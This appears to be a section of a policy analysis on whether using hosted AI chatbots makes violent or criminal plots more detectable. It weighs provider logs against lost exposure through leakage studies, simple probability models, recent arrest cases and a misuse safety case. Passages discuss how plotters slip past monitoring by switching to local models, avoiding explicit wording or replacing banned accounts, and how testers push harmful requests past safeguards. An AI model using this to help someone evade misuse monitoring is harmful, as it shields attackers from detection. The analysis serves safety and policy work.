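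Software for running local models can also save conversations, but the user controls the files and can delete them. If the man planning to attack a public building used such software on his laptop, investigators would probably see the conversations only after the attack, unless someone who knew him gave them a reason to seize the laptop earlier.

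## Does consulting a hosted model make a plot more detectable overall?

Whether consulting a hosted model makes a plot more detectable depends on what the plotter would have done without it. Using the model creates a log, which gives the provider a chance to notice the plot. But the model's help may also keep him from asking an accomplice, posting on a forum or making a clumsy mistake, any of which could have exposed him. The plot becomes harder to detect overall if avoiding these risks lowers his chance of being caught by more than the log raises it.

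### The same plot without AI

Without AI, a man planning to attack a public building might visit it several times, until a guard recognises him. He might ask a friend for help, or ask strangers on a forum, one of whom could be an undercover officer. A hosted model could answer some of his questions at home, but he would still have to get a weapon and travel to the building.

Contact with other people has exposed many plots. According to START (2017), a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, 82% of jihadist plots in the United States failed wholly or partly because somebody intervened. Most of those cases involved government surveillance or informants who entered the plot early. Stanford FSI's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* gives the sample as 121 plots between 1993 and 2017. Informants can get into a plot much more easily when the plotter is looking for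 help, so a plotter who gets help from a model instead may never meet one.

The Institute for Homeland Security Solutions' *Building on Clues* examined 86 foiled and completed plots against American targets from 1999 to 2009. According to The American Prospect, it found that observations by police or the public led to the discovery of more than 80% of the foiled plots, while intelligence reports supplied the first clue in 19%. This may be compatible with START's finding, since police can send in an informant after a neighbour calls them. Both studies rely on public information, so they could miss plots that intelligence agencies stopped in secret.

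AI help would remove only some of these clues. *Suspicious preoperational activities and law enforcement interdiction of terrorist plots* found that making threats, conducting surveillance, and recruiting or raising money each predicted that police would stop a plot. A model might reduce the need for recruits and for some visits to the target, but it can't stop an attacker from making threats. It also can't undo earlier crimes, which could already have brought the attacker to the attention of the police. CNA (2024), an American research organisation, cites a study in which 40% of violent extremists had committed a crime before their attack.

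An attacker without AI would probably use a search engine, so he might leave a log anyway. *Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers* examined 223 convicted terrorists in the UK and found that those who had planned an attack were more likely to have learned online than those who had only given support. Many plots therefore left online traces before chatbots existed.

A search record is usually harder to interpret than a chat log. A query may be only a few words long, and someone who types "museum opening hours" doesn't explain why he wants to know. In a chat, he may describe his situation, correct the model's misunderstandings and ask follow-up questions. Police have mainly used search records to investigate crimes they already knew about. An attacker who switches from a search engine to a hosted model therefore probably raises his chance of being discovered early, which is small with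 search alone. After an attack the difference matters less, because investigators with a suspect can make good use of either record.

If plotters who used AI were caught more often than those who didn't, that wouldn't prove that using AI made them easier to detect, because the two groups may differ in other ways. *Study shows radicalization is now more likely to take place online* (2022), a Nottingham Trent University summary, describes a study of 437 people convicted of extremist offences in England and Wales. It reports that attackers radicalised mainly online were the most likely to have their plots foiled at the planning stage. Professionals had also rated the online group as the least capable, so these attackers may have been caught because of their internet use or because they were bad at plotting. People who need a chatbot's help to plan an attack may also be less capable than other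 plotters.

### How often attackers tell someone

Threat-assessment researchers use "leakage" to mean telling a third party about an intention to do harm. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) studied 170 people who carried out mass shootings in the United States. Of these, 79 had revealed an intention to do harm, but only 35 of those 79, or about one in five of all the shooters, had threatened a shooting specifically.

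Other studies cover different kinds of attacker. A 2016 study by RUSI, a British defence think tank, examined lone-actor terrorists in Europe, and *Leaking in terrorist attacks* reviewed the international research on politically and religiously motivated attacks. *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide* reviewed research on people who killed a partner or former partner. The table also includes two earlier studies that Peterson and colleagues summarise.

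| People or attacks studied | Share with some leakage | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| 170 US mass shooters, 1966–2019 | 46.5% | Telling anyone of an intention to do harm |
| 115 public mass shooters, 1990–2014 | 58% | Leakage |
| 37 school shootings | 81% | At least one other person knew beforehand |
| European lone-actor terrorists | 46% | Revealing extreme views or an intention to act |
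| Terrorist offenders in many studies | Up to 90% | Any type of leaking |
| Killers of partners, in 39 publications | 16–97% | Stating an intention to kill, or threatening with a weapon |

The figures vary so much partly because they are based on different definitions of leakage. RUSI's definition includes a man telling his brother that he hates the government, but that remark gives the brother little reason to call the police.

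These percentages measure how often attackers told someone about their plans, not how often plots were discovered. Every shooter in Peterson's sample went on to kill at least four people, including those who had told someone. They told colleagues, partners and friends far more often than people whose job was to respond. Of the 79 who told someone, only two told the police and three told a mental health professional. The sample also excludes plotters who were stopped because a friend reported them, so leakage may be more common among all plotters than among those who succeeded.

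Most of the 79 spoke to someone in person, and only ten revealed their intentions online. Some people who would once have told a colleague may now tell a chatbot instead. Peterson and colleagues found that leakage was more common among shooters who had been suicidal or had received counselling, and they interpret leakage as a cry for help. Someone who can get a sympathetic answer from a chatbot at any hour might no longer feel the need to tell a colleague.

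A person might also tell both a chatbot and other people. Darren Zhou was harassing his ex-girlfriend while he wrote to ChatGPT about killing her, so using the chatbot evidently didn't make him discreet. According to 박, he told it that he had sent her photographs of guns.

A private chat is also unlikely to satisfy people who want an audience. CNA's *Fame Seeking Fixation and Leakage* (2026) found that offenders who sought fame or were obsessed with mass violence were more likely to reveal their plans explicitly, for example by posting details online. Peterson and colleagues found no association between fame-seeking and leakage after controlling for other factors, but only 12 of their 170 shooters had a clear fame-seeking motive, so they could easily have missed an association.

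### A simple model

Let p0 be the chance that someone discovers the plot through ordinary channels in time to stop it if the plotter doesn't use AI, and let p1 be that chance if he does. Let q be the chance that the provider's log leads to timely action.

With AI, the plot stays hidden only if it escapes both the ordinary channels and the log. If these are independent, the chance of escaping both is (1 − p1)(1 − q), so the total chance of discovery is:

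1 − (1 − p1)(1 − q)

This is higher than p0 only if:

q > (p0 − p1) ÷ (1 − p1)

The ratio is the exposure that AI help removes divided by the share of plots that the ordinary channels still miss, the only plots where the log can make a difference.

Suppose p0 is 30% and p1 is 20%. These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured either. The log would then have to lead to timely action in more than 12.5% of cases to make up for the lost exposure.

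For that to happen, the provider's systems have to flag the plotter, someone has to act on the flag, and they have to do it before the attack. If the chances are 50%, 40% and 50%, q is only 10%, even though each step alone has a reasonable chance. The total chance of discovery is then 28%, slightly lower than without AI. If the provider acted on 80% of the flags instead of 40%, q would rise to 20% and the total to 36%.

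All three steps seem to have worked in a case from Brazil. InternetUA's *ChatGPT розкрив план убивства дитини* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a story in the German newspaper Bild, reports that a 36-year-old farmer spent more than two months discussing with ChatGPT how to kill his eight-year-old son and then himself. He also looked for information on making poison. The FBI received a warning and passed it to a cybercrime unit in Brazil's justice ministry. Police arrested the farmer the day before the planned killing and found a rope and four bottles of an unknown substance in his home.

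The Tumbler Ridge case failed at the middle step. OpenAI flagged the account but didn't tell the police, so a faster classifier would have made no difference. A provider that wants to raise q should find out which step fails most often before it spends money on better detection.

### More discoveries and more attacks

AI may also help the plotters who escape discovery, so a higher chance of discovery doesn't guarantee fewer attacks. In the next table, AI raises their chance of success from 20% to 30%. Each column starts with 100 plots.

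| | Without AI | With AI, q = 10% | With AI, q = 20% | With AI, q = 42% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plots discovered in time | 30 | 28 | 36 | 54 |
| Plots not discovered | 70 | 72 | 64 | 46 |
| Success rate of undiscovered plots | 20% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| **Completed attacks** | **14** | **22** | **19** | **14** |

When q is 20%, discoveries rise from 30 to 36 and completed attacks rise from 14 to 19. The provider could correctly say that its log had made plotters easier to catch, even though the public had become less safe. Bringing attacks back down to 14 would require a q of about 42%, which means each of the three steps would have to work about three-quarters of the time.

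The table also keeps the number of plots fixed at 100. If AI encouraged another 20 people to try, the number of attacks in the last column would rise from 14 to about 17.

AI can also make a plot less likely to be discovered by shortening it. *Terror Queues* (2026) models terrorism as a race between detection and attack. New plots appear over time, and each stays undetected until agents find it or the plotters attack. The detection rate depends on how many agents are free, since those dealing with a known plot can't look for others.

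The chance that agents detect a plot before the attack is the detection rate divided by the sum of the detection and attack rates. If the detection rate is 3 and the attack rate is 7, the chance is 3 ÷ 10, or 30%. If AI halves the time a plot takes, the attack rate doubles to 14 and the chance of detection falls to 3 ÷ 17, or about 18%. The detection rate stays at 3 because the plotter is just as careless each week as before, but there are fewer weeks in which someone might notice him.

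Halving the time is probably a generous assumption for a physical attack. A chatbot can shorten the planning, as GAO found, but the attacker would still have to buy and build things. It could speed up computer attacks much more.

Detection also depends on how the police spend their time. If providers referred thousands of harmless users, the agents who visited them would have less time for ordinary leads. This would lower the chance of catching actual plotters, including those who had never used AI.

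### People who are careless everywhere

The formula assumes that detection through the log is independent of detection through ordinary channels. But a man who boasts to his colleagues may also boast to a chatbot, so the log would often expose someone the police would have found anyway.

Suppose the ordinary channels would expose 20 of 100 plotters and the log would also expose 20. Together they would expose 20 if these are the same people and 40 if there is no overlap. If the two kinds of detection are independent, the expected total is 36, which is near the optimistic end of that range.

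A milder overlap lowers combined detection less. If half the plotters are careless and half are careful, each channel might catch 35% of the careless ones and 5% of the careful ones. Each channel still catches 20% overall, but together they catch about 34%, rather than the 36% they would catch if their detections were independent.

For some plotters, the provider's log might be the only warning. A lonely man with no friends to alarm, for example, may tell a chatbot his plans. The Brazilian farmer may have been such a person, since InternetUA mentions no tip from anyone who knew him.

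Two weak warnings can also be much more useful together. Police might not act on a sister's vague worry alone, or on a chatbot referral with no named target, but might act if they receive both.

### Different kinds of attacker

The answer depends on who is plotting. The numbers below are also invented, but are based on what is known about how each kind of attacker works. "Discovery" here includes a provider stopping an operation by closing accounts or warning victims, because states rarely allow their own hackers to be arrested.

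| Attacker | p0 | p1 | q needed | q assumed | Total with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive individual | 40% | 35% | 8% | 20% | 48% |
| Careful lone planner | 20% | 15% | 6% | 2% | 17% |
| Criminal group | 30% | 15% | 18% | 15% | 28% |
| State service | 10% | 8% | 2% | 10% | 17% |

The log increases the risk of detection most for an impulsive individual. He often says what he intends, and the model's practical help doesn't conceal much because he wasn't planning carefully anyway. The difficult step is acting in time. In the research on killings of partners, people announced their intentions anywhere from one day to two years beforehand, so police would sometimes have had almost no time to respond.

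A recent Australian case illustrates another difficulty. *Man arrested after allegedly discussing Sydney childcare mass shooting plans* (Singh, 2026) reports that David Lan Thackray, 29, allegedly told Claude he would go out "right now" and shoot children at a childcare centre. Interpol flagged the chats, and police arrested him on 18 October 2026. Singh doesn't explain how Interpol learned of the chats. Thackray's lawyer said the messages were a stress-induced outburst after he had tried to use Claude to treat an ear infection.

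Thackray is charged with using a communications service to menace, harass or offend, and no court has decided whether he meant what he wrote. If he did, the log may have prevented a massacre. If his lawyer is right, there was no plot to discover, and his arrest shouldn't count towards q.

The careful lone planner wants to attack a public building but asks the model only practical questions. He doesn't need much help, so using the model reduces his exposure only slightly, and a q of 6% would be enough to offset that reduction. But if he never mentions violence, q may be lower than 6%.

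A criminal group has more exposure that AI could remove, because every skilled accomplice could inform on the others and AI can replace some of them. AI can also help hide the group's work. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes attackers who had AI agents test malicious code against security products to make the code harder to detect.

Fraudsters still have to deal with their victims, who can complain. According to Sophia (2026), OpenAI estimated that the romance scam it exposed in February 2026 was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. With that many victims, somebody would probably have gone to the police eventually. A break-in may be over within hours, which lowers q.

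A state service already has trained staff and its own security rules, so AI saves it labour but probably removes few of the mistakes that would have exposed it. Even a small q therefore makes discovery more likely. OpenAI notes that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation, but a service that uses a hosted model only for paperwork can still expose the rest of the operation, as happened with the campaign against Sanae Takaichi.

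A state that is discovered, however, often loses some accounts and has to change its methods, while the impulsive individual may go to prison. The same value of q can therefore prevent far more harm in one case than in the other.

### Bans that only slow people down

A ban can reduce misuse without exposing anyone, because getting a new account takes time and some people will give up. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) try to measure this effect for a hypothetical AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a chosen limit.

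The developer first pays a team of testers to get harmful requests past the safeguards. When a tester would have been banned, the developer tells them so and adds a penalty to their recorded time, because real bans would make testers waste much of their time opening new accounts. A separate team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get past the identity checks for new accounts.

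The developer then estimates the expected yearly harm as:

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the average damage if one succeeds. p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t on the attempt, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to spend. Safeguards shift p(t) to the right. If a user needs 30 days to reach a given chance of success with an unprotected model, and would lose another 40 to refusals and bans, he reaches the same chance after 70 days.

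As a simplified example, suppose ten novices a year start an attempt that takes eight weeks with the model's help. Six would persist for eight weeks, but only two would persist for 20. If each is banned four times and needs three weeks each time to open another account, the attempt takes 20 weeks, and the number who finish falls from six to two. If they can buy stolen accounts and lose only a day each time, nearly all six will finish. How much a ban helps depends heavily on how easily people can replace an account.

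Clymer and colleagues state their assumptions openly and acknowledge that some are false, though they argue that a developer can make all of them conservative. Several matter for the question of detection:

- **The number of attempts is fixed.** This leaves out people whom the safeguards deter, which makes the estimated risk too high. It also leaves out people who try only because AI makes an attack look feasible, which makes it too low.
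- **Users make the same requests in the same order, only more slowly.** A banned user who moves to an open-weight model doesn't fit this description. He may lose an afternoon rather than three weeks.
- **AI affects risk only through the time an attempt takes.** Reports to the police appear in the list of safeguards, but the equation has no term for arrest. It also has no term for the accomplices and forum posts that AI makes unnecessary.

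Adding arrests would be fairly simple. If the log led to timely action in 20% of attempts, regardless of how long they took, the expected harm would fall by a fifth. But the developer would also have to subtract the chance of discovery that AI had removed. With p0 at 30% and p1 at 20%, the share of attempts that escape ordinary discovery would rise from 70% to 80%, cancelling more than half of that gain.

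Delay also gives relatives and police more time to notice the plot, a benefit the equation omits. In the race between agents and plotters, doubling the length of the plot halves the attack rate from 7 to 3.5 and raises the chance of detection from 30% to 46%, even if the provider never tells anyone about the ban.

This approach suits long projects. The safety case defines an attempt as more than two weeks of work, and Clymer and colleagues say it would be hard to justify for harms that require only a few requests. The man planning to attack a public building might ask all his questions in one evening, before anyone could ban him.

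### Does the log put people off?

A plotter who knows about the log might abandon the attack, plan it without AI or move to a model on his own computer. These choices have very different effects. The table is based on the earlier assumptions, with q at 20%, and on the generous assumption that the local model is as useful as the hosted one.

| What the plotter does | Discovered in time | Succeeds if not discovered | Chance of a completed attack |
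|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps using the hosted model | 36% | 30% | 19.2% |
| Plans without AI | 30% | 20% | 14% |
| Uses a local open-weight model | 20% | 30% | 24% |
| Gives up | – | – | 0% |

Persuading one plotter to give up offsets the extra attacks caused by four others switching to a local model. If a weaker local model gave a plotter only a 24% chance of success, switching would not change the danger. Someone who plans without AI is less likely to be discovered than someone who stays on the hosted model, but is still less dangerous here.

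Nobody appears to have measured how many plotters make each choice. An experiment would be hard to design because people who abandon a plot rarely tell researchers about it.

Monitoring deters plotters only if they believe it happens, so a news story about an arrest could deter more of them than better classifiers would. 박 reports that besides his probation, Zhou lost his job at an investment bank and had to wear an electronic tag for two years. Someone who reads that may decide not to threaten an ex-girlfriend, or may still plan to do it but avoid mentioning it to ChatGPT.

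Publicity about chatbot arrests could teach the more careful plotters to go elsewhere, leaving the careless ones in the log. Social media companies have faced a similar problem. Investigators found one terrorist because she used an Islamic State flag as her profile picture, according to the terrorism researcher Whittaker (quoted in Leiden University, 2022). He argues that such people are better protected from investigation if they move from Facebook to encrypted apps.

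The threat of prison probably matters little to attackers who expect to die, though they may still worry that the police will stop them before they can attack. In Peterson's sample, 121 of the 168 shooters with a recorded answer had been suicidal beforehand or intended to die in the attack.

Peterson and colleagues also warn that an inappropriate response to leakage will discourage people from revealing their intentions. It might be an improvement if a suicidal teenager told a friend or a teacher instead of a chatbot, but if he told nobody, the provider and the people around him would both lose their best chance of finding out.
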